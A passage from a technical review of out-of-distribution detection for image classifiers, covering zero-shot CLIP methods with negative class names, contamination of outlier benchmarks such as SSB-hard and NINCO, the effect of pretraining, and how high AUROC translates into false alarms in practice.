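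Which score works best depends on both the list of names and the model. When De la Jara and colleagues compared five scores that use only the familiar names, changing the model alone changed which one performed best on 7 of 13 tasks. They recommend that developers retest a detector whenever they change either the familiar data or the model. The need to retest weakens one advantage of zero-shot detection, that a user can switch tasks just by editing the list.

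## Does it help to name the possible outliers?

Naming the possible outliers helps a lot if the developer knows exactly what they are. Otherwise, a long list of general names works well for far outliers but much less well for near ones.

### When the developer knows the names

Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of both the familiar classes and the outlier classes, which makes 110 names for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. The detection score is the total probability that CLIP gives to the 100 familiar names. The experiments with a few outlier pictures computed the score the same way, but here the detector gets no example pictures.

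Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%, close to the 96.23% that the hybrid model reached after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. With the added names, the model can match a CIFAR-10 automobile to "automobile" instead of "pickup truck". In the reverse direction, AUROC rose from 89.17% to the same 94.68%. The two figures match because swapping the datasets' roles turns each score into one minus itself, which leaves AUROC unchanged. For house numbers, with the CIFAR-100 names as the familiar list, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

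To get these results, the tester had to know all ten outlier classes and that no other kind of outlier would appear. The detector is in effect a 110-class classifier that reports only whether its answer is one of the 100 normal classes or one of the ten outlier classes. The experiment doesn't show how it would handle an object from any other class.

Fort and colleagues also made a second list without any knowledge of the outliers, by putting "the opposite of" before each familiar name. This gave 61.37% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 71.89% in the reverse direction, worse than the familiar names alone. A second list therefore doesn't help unless its names describe something the outliers resemble.

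### Generating names for each picture

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, object that developers rarely know the outliers' names in practice. Their method, ZOC, generates candidate names from the picture itself:

1. Train a text generator to write captions from CLIP's image embeddings, using a public collection of captioned photographs.
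2. For a new picture, generate a caption, and at each position keep the 35 most probable words instead of only the best one.
3. Add all these words to the familiar names, and compute CLIP's probabilities over the combined list.
4. Flag the picture if the generated words get a large share of the probability.

ZOC can flag an outlier even when the generator doesn't find the right name. In one example, the familiar classes were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the picture showed a boat. The generator didn't produce the word "boat", but other words it produced fitted the picture better than the familiar names did, so ZOC still flagged it.

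Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on CIFAR-100, with 20 classes as familiar and the other 80 as outliers. It scored 82.1% AUROC, compared with 78.1% for MSP on CLIP's probabilities for the familiar names. A detector fine-tuned from CLIP on images of the familiar classes did slightly better, at 83.5%. Averaged over five datasets, however, ZOC scored 91.0%, compared with 89.9% for the fine-tuned detector.

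ZOC's main weakness is that it also generates names for familiar pictures. When "espresso" was a familiar class, the generator produced "coffee", which fitted one espresso picture so well that ZOC gave the picture a high outlier score. This problem grows with the number of familiar classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, tried to adapt ZOC to the 1,000 ImageNet classes by using a newer model to describe the pictures and ChatGPT to remove words too similar to the familiar names. The adapted version scored 81.79% on mostly far outliers, while Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which uses only the familiar names, scored 90.82%.

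### Teaching CLIP the word "no"

The failure of "the opposite of" suggests that CLIP handles negation badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* by comparing dog pictures with ordinary and negated phrases about dogs and cats. A model that understood negation would match the pictures with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo without a cat". CLIP's similarity scores for all four kinds of phrase overlapped heavily, so it could not tell which phrases fit the pictures.

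Their solution, CLIPN, adds a second text network that starts as a copy of CLIP's own. Wang and colleagues trained it on a public dataset of about three million captioned images and left the original networks unchanged. Each caption had a negated version, partly made of learned vectors instead of words. Training taught the new network to match a picture with the negated captions of other pictures, but not with the negated version of its own. It also pushed the embeddings of each caption and its negation apart.

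For a new picture, CLIPN computes the usual probability pₖ for each familiar class k, and a probability nₖ that the "no" phrase for that class fits better than the ordinary one. It then creates a probability for "none of these":

p(unknown) = 1 − [p₁(1 − n₁) + … + p_K(1 − n_K)]

Suppose a picture gets probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.2 for horse, and "no" probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. CLIPN multiplies each class probability by one minus its "no" probability and adds the results, which gives 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22, so p(unknown) is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. CLIPN flags the picture because 0.78 is higher than any of the three class probabilities. This rule has no threshold, so the developer doesn't need familiar pictures to set one.

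On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, CLIPN scored 88.06% AUROC, compared with 77.83% for MSP on the same CLIP model. But the best simple score, the highest similarity without a softmax, reached 85.20%, so CLIPN's second text network added less than three points. With ImageNet as the familiar data and mostly far outliers, CLIPN averaged 93.10%, compared with 90.76% for MCM.

### Mining names from a dictionary

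Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, takes its extra names from WordNet, a large database of English words. It needs no training and no pictures. The method works as follows:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives as candidates, and embed each one with CLIP's text network.
2. Measure how similar each candidate is to the familiar class names. The measure uses the class at the 5% mark, which is about the 50th most similar of 1,000 classes, so that a few unusual class names don't distort the result.
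3. Keep the 10,000 candidates that are least similar to the familiar classes. These are the negative names.
4. Score each picture by how much of the probability goes to the familiar names.

With s(x, y) for the cosine similarity between picture x and name y, the score is:

S(x) = F / (F + N)

F is the sum of exp(s(x, y)/0.01) over the familiar names, and N is the same sum over the negative names. Jiang and colleagues split the negative names into 100 groups, compute the score with each group, and average the results. Averaging limits the effect on the score when a familiar picture happens to match one of the negative names.

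The table gives made-up similarities for two pictures, with three familiar and three negative names.

| Name | List | Picture of a dog | Picture of a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Familiar | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Cat | Familiar | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Horse | Familiar | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wolf | Negative | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Glacier | Negative | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trumpet | Negative | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Because the similarities are divided by 0.01, each extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies a name's weight by about 2.7. The wolf picture's similarity to "wolf" is 0.03 higher than its similarity to "dog", so "wolf" gets about 20 times the weight. The other names hardly matter, and the score is about 1/(1 + 20), or 0.05. The dog picture scores 0.98. MCM would barely separate the two, with scores of 0.352 and 0.350.

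Without "wolf" on the negative list, both pictures score above 0.999, because "glacier" and "trumpet" fit the wolf far worse than "dog" does. Detecting a near outlier therefore requires a negative name that fits it better than the closest familiar name. The name of a similar animal, such as "coyote", might work, but an unrelated name would not.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data, NegLabel averaged 94.21% AUROC on four sets of mostly far outliers. Its FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) was 25.40%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. The improvement was greatest for photographs of plants, of which NegLabel accepted only 1.91%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how different the plants are from ImageNet's classes, many of which are animals and foods.

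Some of the advantage may come from tuning. With the ordinary phrase "a photo of a…", NegLabel scored 91.34%, barely above MCM's 90.82%. The 94.21% comes from the phrase "the nice…", the best of eight templates that Jiang and colleagues compared on the same four sets of outliers as the main result. Replacing the WordNet dictionary with the titles of English Wikipedia articles also lowered the score, to 88.16%.

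### Does the dictionary give away the answers?

A dictionary with tens of thousands of words may contain the names of the test outliers. It certainly does when a test uses some ImageNet classes as outliers for others, because ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. The selection step may still discard those names.

Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the vocabulary is large enough. They compare it to testing CLIP on classes that it probably saw in training, which is standard practice. The argument is reasonable because the same dictionary would be available in real use, and the developer doesn't have to guess which words will matter. But the results apply best to outliers that resemble something with a common name, and less to outliers such as a new kind of manufacturing defect, which may not resemble anything in the dictionary.

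Jiang and colleagues gave the detector the real names of the test outliers, as Fort and colleagues had done. AUROC rose from 94.21% to 96.88%, and the share of outliers accepted fell from 25.40% to 14.69%. Knowing the names would therefore remove much of the remaining error, though it made almost no difference to AUROC for plants (99.49% and 99.57%).

### Why distant names can miss near outliers

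Jiang and colleagues justify their selection rule with a simple model in which each negative name independently matches a familiar picture with probability p₁ and an outlier with a higher probability p₂. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, 100 names give an average of one match for a familiar picture and two for an outlier. Chance variation is about as large as the difference, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 names, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the groups hardly overlap.

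The model depends on p₂ being clearly higher than p₁, which is less likely for near outliers. A wolf looks much more like a dog than like a glacier or a trumpet, so names chosen for being unlike "dog" will probably match a wolf about as rarely as they match a dog. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because a picture that matches "wolf" will usually match "timber wolf" too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that extra names stop helping when they overlap in meaning with earlier ones or fit familiar pictures too well.

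Their experiments show that names can be too distant to help detect even far outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over the four outlier sets for lists of different lengths.

| Negative names | Least similar to the familiar classes | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 90.27% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 91.67% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 92.01% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 92.16% |

The 100 most distant names were almost useless, because they were unlike the outliers as well as the familiar classes. 100 random names did far better. Selecting the most distant names beat random selection only when the list was long enough to include names closer to the familiar classes, and much of that advantage disappeared when the list grew to 50,000.

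The 5% rule may also treat near outliers unevenly. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a missing breed's name is similar to far more than 50 familiar classes, and the rule will probably discard it. ImageNet has very few flowers, so a flower's name can stay on the list even if it closely resembles the name of one of them. Keeping such names could help detect unfamiliar flowers, but it also causes false alarms.

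### Results on near outliers, and attempts to repair the list

Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, found three kinds of false alarm in methods that use negative names:

- **Subcategories.** A picture of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to the familiar name "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative name "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP tends to prefer specific names to general ones.
- **Proper nouns.** A picture of a beach matched "costa rica" (0.315) better than "beach" (0.275), although it wasn't taken there.
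- **Pictures that match several names.** A picture of a bee on a flower matched "tickseed sunflower" (0.319) better than "bee" (0.302).

NegRefine deals with the first two by asking a language model whether each negative name is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten familiar classes most similar to it. It removes the name if either is true.

For the third, NegRefine joins a familiar name and a negative name into one phrase and checks whether the phrase fits the picture better than the negative name alone. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 0.344 to the bee picture, 0.025 more than "tickseed sunflower". At a temperature of 0.01, the phrase gets 92% of the probability against the negative name. If the picture showed only the flower, adding "bee" should not improve the match, so the phrase would get about half the probability or less. NegRefine tries the 25 combinations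 of the five best familiar names and the five best negative ones, takes the highest result, doubles it and adds it to the NegLabel score.

Ansari and colleagues compared these methods on a single CLIP model with a ViT-Base image network, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data. The table shows AUROC, then FPR95. CSP extends NegLabel by combining adjectives with broad category names.

| Detector | Plants (far) | NINCO (near) |
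|---|---|---|
| MCM, familiar names only | 94.59%, 32.20% | 74.34%, 79.33% |
| CLIPN | 96.20%, 19.11% | 78.72%, 66.51% |
| NegLabel | 99.49%, 1.91% | 77.30%, 68.70% |
| CSP | 99.60%, 1.54% | 77.88%, 68.65% |
| NegRefine | 99.57%, 1.47% | 81.92%, 61.96% |

NegLabel removed 94% of MCM's errors on plants but only 13% on NINCO, as we would expect if distant names seldom fit near outliers. NegRefine, which starts from CSP's negative names, raised AUROC on NINCO by another four points but still accepted 62% of the near outliers.

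A larger model seems to help more than negative names do. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a ViT-Huge CLIP model with only the familiar names, and it accepted 49.00% of the NINCO outliers as familiar, although its training data also differed.

NegLabel did better on easier near tests. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the ten classes of ImageNet-10 as outliers, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.19% for NegLabel and 87.20% for MCM. NegLabel accepted 40.20% of the outliers as familiar, compared with 60.00% for MCM.

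Negative names are now also used in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose the negative names instead of taking them from a dictionary, then compares each one with every familiar name.

### Is a finite list the real problem?

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that any finite list of names assumes a closed world. A model like CLIP may have seen almost every kind of object in training, but it can only classify a picture as one of the names it receives. If the right name is missing, it picks a wrong one.

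To measure this, they tested each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures twice. The first test used all 1,000 class names. The second left out the name of the picture's own class, so every available answer was wrong and the picture counted as an outlier. This is a hard test because the outliers come from the same collection as the familiar pictures, and many have similar classes among the remaining 999.

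CLIP classified 31,023 pictures correctly in the first test. At the MSP threshold that kept 95% of those correct answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. The rest came from about 34,000 of the 50,000 outliers. If every answer had been accepted, 38.3% would have been correct, so the threshold helped only a little. All six image-text classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested had the same problem, with 46% to 58% of accepted answers correct, depending on the model and score.

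Miller and colleagues tested whether a longer list of names helps, since a list of every possible name would in theory solve the problem. They added classes from WordNet that were related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely. As the list grew, the models classified familiar pictures less accurately and became worse at recognising pictures whose class was missing, because the added names gave each picture more chances to match a wrong one.

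They also tried meaningless negative names, such as "braxl". The model rejects a picture if it matches one of these strings better than it matches any class name. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 of them. AUPR measures how well MSP separates correct answers from the remaining outliers.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar pictures | Outliers rejected by the strings | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
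| CLIP | 62.1% to 57.3% | 30% | 71.5% to 72.8% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% to 61.2% | 25% | 74.7% to 74.6% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% to 68.4% | 54% | 79.1% to 84.6% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% to 69.1% | 58% | 80.7% to 85.4% |

For ImageBind and LanguageBind, meaningless strings used as negative names caught more than half of the outliers, so negative names can work without describing the outliers. However, accuracy fell by eight to nine points. CLIP and ALIGN lost less accuracy but gained almost nothing in AUPR. Miller and colleagues found that for some models, the strings mostly caught outliers that the models already gave low confidence.

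NegLabel avoids part of this problem. It chooses the class from the familiar names alone and uses the negative names only for the detection score, so they can't change a picture's label. But a familiar picture that matches a negative name still gets a low score, and the detector may flag it as an outlier. NegRefine tries to fix these false alarms.

NegLabel's results also qualify the claim that longer lists make things worse. Miller and colleagues added related names as further classes to recognise, whereas Jiang and colleagues added distant names as evidence of an outlier. Their detector improved until the list reached about 10,000 names, then got worse as the new names came closer to the familiar classes, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding. The objection to longer lists is therefore weakest for far outliers, which distant names can cover with little harm. It is much stronger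 for near outliers, because the names that would catch them are also the most likely to match familiar pictures.

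## Do the benchmarks measure what they claim to?

The benchmarks only partly measure what they claim to. Several popular collections of ImageNet outliers contain many pictures of objects from ImageNet's own classes, which distorts comparisons between detectors. Pretraining still helps a lot on outliers that researchers have checked by hand. But even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare.

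### Familiar objects among the outliers

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected the outlier datasets that researchers commonly use when the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k are the familiar data. They count an image as an outlier only if it shows no object from any of those classes, even in the background. In a random sample of 400 images from each dataset, after excluding unclear ones, the share that showed a familiar object was 59.5% for Places (photographs of scenes), 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. The larger figures have a margin of error of about five points.

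Contamination is categorical when the outlier class itself overlaps with a familiar one. For example, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has "hay", while SSB-hard has "rainbow lorikeet" and ImageNet-1k has "lorikeet". SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, where one class can contain another and some names are misleading. Most pictures labelled "police dog", for instance, show German shepherds, which are a familiar class.

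Contamination is incidental when the outlier class is new but the picture also shows something familiar. For example, a picture of the sky may include a plane, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras. How much this matters depends on the definition of an outlier, whereas categorical contamination is an error under any definition. Someone who cares only about a picture's main subject might accept "sky" as an outlier even with a plane in it.

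Both kinds of contamination can make a better model look worse. One supposed outlier shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. A ViT recognised the pole with an MSP above the threshold, so the test counted a correct answer as a failure to detect an outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, and the test counted this as a success. In a picture of a flying fox, the ViT correctly identified oranges in the background. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test again counted a success.

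Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images and scoring a ViT again. In Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, 57% of the images had shown in-distribution classes. After their removal, the share of outliers accepted as in-distribution fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, improved more on both datasets, so contamination had made its advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

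Familiar objects in a benchmark can change which detector appears to be best. Adaloglou and colleagues deliberately included Places as an example of a bad benchmark. Of six detectors that use class names, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) came first on Places, with 92.3% AUROC. It came last, with 92.5%, on NINCOv2, a hand-picked collection with almost no familiar objects.

The CIFAR tests have similar flaws. Besides the fox and the kangaroo, Fort and colleagues found a tractor among CIFAR-10's trucks, although "tractor" is a CIFAR-100 class.

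### Does contamination put a ceiling on AUROC?

Suppose that a share p of the supposed outliers is really familiar, and that a detector scores those images like any other familiar image. A random familiar image then scores higher than one of them half the time. At best, it scores higher than a genuine outlier every time. The highest possible AUROC is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2

For SSB-hard, p is 0.416, so the AUROC ceiling is about 79%. Contamination also sets a floor on FPR95. A threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images also keeps 95% of the contaminated ones, so even a perfect detector would accept about 40% of the SSB-hard images (0.95 × 41.6%).

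Some detectors have beaten these ceilings. The table compares the ceilings with scores from Adaloglou and colleagues (for Places and Textures) and from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which reports the best results on eleven outlier collections.

| Outliers | Share showing a familiar object | Ceiling on AUROC | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 92.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
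| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The arithmetic is correct, so the assumption must be wrong, and these detectors give contaminated images lower scores than ordinary familiar images. On SSB-hard, the 92.7% comes from ViM, a detector that combines a classifier's logits with a measure of how far an embedding lies outside the main directions of the familiar data. The best detector scores 94.4% on the 208 SSB-hard images that Bitterwolf and colleagues judged clean. Even if ViM matched that on every clean image, to average 92.7% it would have to score familiar images above contaminated ones about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% that the ceiling assumes.

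There are two plausible reasons for this. Incidental objects are often small, partly hidden or in the background, whereas ImageNet pictures usually centre on their object. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21k may also have learned "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet" as separate classes, so it can tell them apart even though every rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet.

A score above the ceiling is therefore not clearly a good result. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, a detector that flags a rainbow lorikeet wrongly rejects a familiar bird, but the benchmark counts this as a success. The ceiling still applies to a detector that accepts every familiar object, and on SSB-hard such a detector would score worse than one that rejects many of them.

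### Why the ceiling is different with 200 classes

Some tests use only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar data but keep the same outlier collections. This changes which images are contaminated. If "lorikeet" isn't among the 200 classes, a rainbow lorikeet is a genuine outlier that a detector should flag.

Barkley and colleagues report 86.5% on SSB-hard with frozen DINOv3-Large features, but their familiar data had 200 classes, so the score isn't comparable with scores for all 1,000. It is consistent with the ceiling argument, because the ceiling should be higher when fewer classes count as familiar. If the familiar objects in SSB-hard were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, with one in each contaminated image, using 200 classes would leave only a fifth of those images contaminated. The contaminated share would drop from 41.6% to about 8%, and the ceiling would rise from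 79% to about 96%. The true figures depend on which 200 classes the test uses.

### A test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult outlier dataset automatically, because filtering the images would require a detector that already solves the problem. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes; 35 of the classes come from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from other datasets and websites.

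They first checked each class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected any class that could fall under an ImageNet-1k name. For example, they ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet-1k has a class named "orangutan", even though that class's label gives only the scientific name of the Bornean species. Then they inspected every image by hand and removed those that contained an object from an ImageNet-1k class, those they were unsure about, and those in which the outlier wasn't visible.

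To help inspectors remember the 1,000 classes, the screen showed a ViT's five top guesses for each image. Inspectors were probably more likely to notice an object from one of those classes if the ViT had recognised it, which could slightly favour ViTs in later tests. The out-of-distribution classes also aren't a random sample of what a model might encounter, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them to be varied and difficult.

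### Does pretraining still help on clean outliers?

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 classifiers on NINCO with 11 detectors, and also tried CLIP without ImageNet training. The table shows FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted), averaged over the 64 classes. "Best detector" is the one that worked best on NINCO for that model, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do a little worse. All the models except the last were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

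| Model | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| BiT | None | 78.0% | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 82.3% | 67.8% | 40.7% |
| DeiT3-Base | None | 85.1% | 67.3% | 56.9% |
| DeiT3-Base | ImageNet-21k | 86.7% | 61.8% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
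| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million extra images | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| ViT-Base | CLIP | 86.6% | 61.9% | 49.1% |
| ViT-Base | CLIP, then part of ImageNet-21k | 87.2% | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-Large, names only | Image-text pairs | 74.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k clearly helped on clean outliers. For ViT-Base, it more than halved the share of outliers that the best detector accepted, and the gain was similar for NINCO classes with and without a counterpart in ImageNet-21k. Part of the benefit comes from greater accuracy, which improves MSP. But the detectors that use the embedding gained more than MSP, which suggests that pretraining also improved the features. The pretrained BiT is less accurate than most of the models trained only on ImageNet-1k, yet with ViM it detects outliers better than any of them.

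Other kinds of pretraining helped less. The EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images was more accurate than the version without them, but its best detector was two points worse. The training method, called noisy student, may explain this. A model trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes labels the extra images, so they add no new classes for the network to tell apart. If pretraining helps mainly by teaching features that the task's own classes don't require, extra images labelled with the same classes should add little. This comparison involves only one model, however.

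CLIP pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave some of the highest accuracies, but its FPR95 was much higher than that of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-21k (49.1% compared with 27.5%). Adding a training stage on the larger classes of ImageNet-21k lowered CLIP's FPR95 to 40.1%. CLIP did worst when it used only the class names.

The Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ViT had the best result of any detector, with a mean AUROC of 95.0%. But that detector was a risky choice for other models, because it beat MSP on only 15 of the 26, while the relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 22.

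The averages hide large differences between classes. The best combination accepted no images from several classes, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which models often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they mistake for bagels. A ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21k correctly labelled 92% of the fur seals, so a similar network can learn to tell fur seals from sea lions if its training classes separate them.

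### Failures on simple synthetic images

A detector that does well on photographs can still fail on much simpler inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, that any good detector should flag. They count a detector as failing on a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

With a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, whether or not the model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. MSP accepted none of them. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination on NINCO, rejected the plain images.

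Such images occur in practice, for example when a camera fails or something covers the lens. Averaging these tests with NINCO would hide failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately.

### How later benchmarks responded

*OpenOOD v1.5* adopted NINCO as a near set for ImageNet a few months after its release, but kept SSB-hard as the other near set and Textures as a far one. Its CIFAR tests exclude 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

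With 1,000 familiar classes, it is hard to decide by meaning alone which outliers are near. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore sorts datasets by difficulty, placing those on which detectors scored lowest in the near group. This is practical, but contamination also lowers scores, so SSB-hard may count as near partly because many of its images show familiar objects.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also provides separate outliers for tuning detectors, from classes that don't appear in the test. Many earlier papers chose a detector's settings using the test outliers, which inflates the results. The suite's first version had even allowed training outliers to share classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

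The developers compared about 40 methods and found that none performed best on every dataset. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k, the best combination on the near ImageNet tests reached 82.16% AUROC there and 96.05% on the far tests. A ViT trained on the same data was five points more accurate but showed no clear advantage in detection, which is further evidence that the ViT's lead in other studies depends on pretraining.

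They also tested whether detectors respond to new classes or merely to unusual pictures. In full-spectrum detection, the familiar images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other changes of style, and newly collected pictures of the same classes. If dogs are a familiar class, a detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog. The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Detectors therefore earn part of their score on standard tests by flagging images that merely look different. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain to a similar cause, the ability to tell which dataset an image came from.

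*Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its 655 outliers from ImageNet's own validation set, which should remove most differences in source and style between the outliers and the familiar images. The best AUROC on this test is 84.2%, and the lowest FPR95 is 65.0%. In the same paper, the best AUROC is 92.7% on SSB-hard and 99.8% on the iNaturalist plants. This gap suggests that some of the success on earlier tests came from differences between collections. The new outliers may also be harder to detect because images that ended up in ImageNet probably look much like the familiar ones.

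Current near-OOD scores depend heavily on the model, so there is no single record. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a new signal to existing detectors and reaches 81.3% on SSB-hard and 88.6% on NINCO with one classifier. The best detector in one comparison in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* scores 80.6% and 88.8%. Adaloglou and colleagues use a much larger CLIP model and class names mined from text, and report 86.0% on SSB and 95.9% on NINCOv2. But the pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance had already scored 95.0% on NINCO in 2023, so a better detector on a weaker model can still score lower than an old detector on a better model.

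### What a high AUROC means in use

A benchmark usually has similar numbers of familiar images and outliers, but in practice outliers may be rare. Fort and colleagues' hybrid model scored 96.23% AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the outliers, it also flagged 18.73% of the familiar images.

Suppose that 1 input in 100 is an outlier, and the detector processes 10,000 inputs:

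- Of the 100 outliers, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 familiar inputs, it flags 18.73%, or about 1,854.
- It raises 1,949 alarms in total, of which 95 are real. That is about 5%.

If half the inputs were outliers, as in the benchmark, about 84% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If 1 input in 100 were an outlier, the detector would have to catch 95% of the outliers while flagging only about 1% of the familiar inputs for half of its alarms to be real.

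A stricter standard for alarms helps somewhat. The best detector on NINCO accepts 27.5% of the outliers when its threshold keeps 95% of familiar images. On the same mix of 10,000 inputs, it would raise about 495 false alarms and catch about 73 of the 100 outliers, so 13% of the alarms would be real. The developer would have fewer alarms to check, but the detector would miss 27 outliers instead of five.

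Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to flagged inputs. In the first example, a hospital that sends flagged images to a doctor would have the doctor review about a fifth of all images, and only 5 of the 100 outliers would go unflagged, which might be worthwhile. Automatically rejecting every flagged input would turn away almost a fifth of the legitimate ones.

These figures also apply only when nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) shows that deliberate image changes too small to matter to a person sharply degrade even the strongest detectors. One large ViT's AUROC fell from 97.98% to 41.33%.

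## What happens when the outliers were in the pretraining data?

Seeing the outliers during pretraining tends to make them easier to detect if the pretraining data had class labels, but it can make them harder to detect if the model was pretrained without labels and the detection score comes from a classifier trained on top of it. This exposure probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in detection from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, although the best evidence for that comes from only nine outlier classes.

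### Had the model already met CIFAR-10's classes?

Fort and colleagues' 96% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 came from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has counterparts for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even its subset ImageNet-1k covers every class except deer, with airliner, sports car, tabby cat, tree frog, sorrel (a horse), container ship, trailer truck, and many kinds of birds and dogs. ImageNet-21k also includes several species of deer. Earlier exposure to these classes may therefore explain part of the high score. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention that other researchers have raised the same doubt about the reverse test, where CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, because its classes also overlap heavily with ImageNet-21k.

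The counterargument is that CIFAR images look nothing like the pretraining images, because they are tiny and become blurred when researchers enlarge them to 224 by 224 pixels for the model. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that a network pretrained on ImageNet has no information about such images, and they count CIFAR-10 as data the network hasn't seen.

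Their own results suggest that this claim is too strong. Their linear probe on a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-1k classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the frozen features must carry a lot of information about cats and trucks even when the pictures are blurred. CIFAR-10 is best seen as partial overlap, since the pretraining data covers the classes but not the style of picture.

### Drawing outliers from the pretraining classes

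Miyai and colleagues wanted a test in which the outliers fully overlap with the pretraining data, in both class and style. Developers increasingly build classifiers on models pretrained on web images, so web pictures that belong to none of the task's classes will often resemble the pretraining data. A malicious user could also submit such pictures deliberately.

All the main models Miyai and colleagues used were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with the class labels (supervised pretraining) and others with only the pictures (self-supervised pretraining). They then trained a linear probe for each task and used MSP as the detection score. Their main set of outliers, ImageNet-30, has pictures from up to 30 ImageNet-1k classes, leaving out any that overlap with the task's own classes. These are validation and extra test images, so the models had trained on the same classes but not on the same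 pictures. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, 13 classes remained, including acorn, airliner, strawberry and toaster.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-100. The last two columns give AUROC.

| Model | Pretraining labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 as outliers | ImageNet-30 as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, supervised | Yes | 75.73% | 75.68% | 89.54% |
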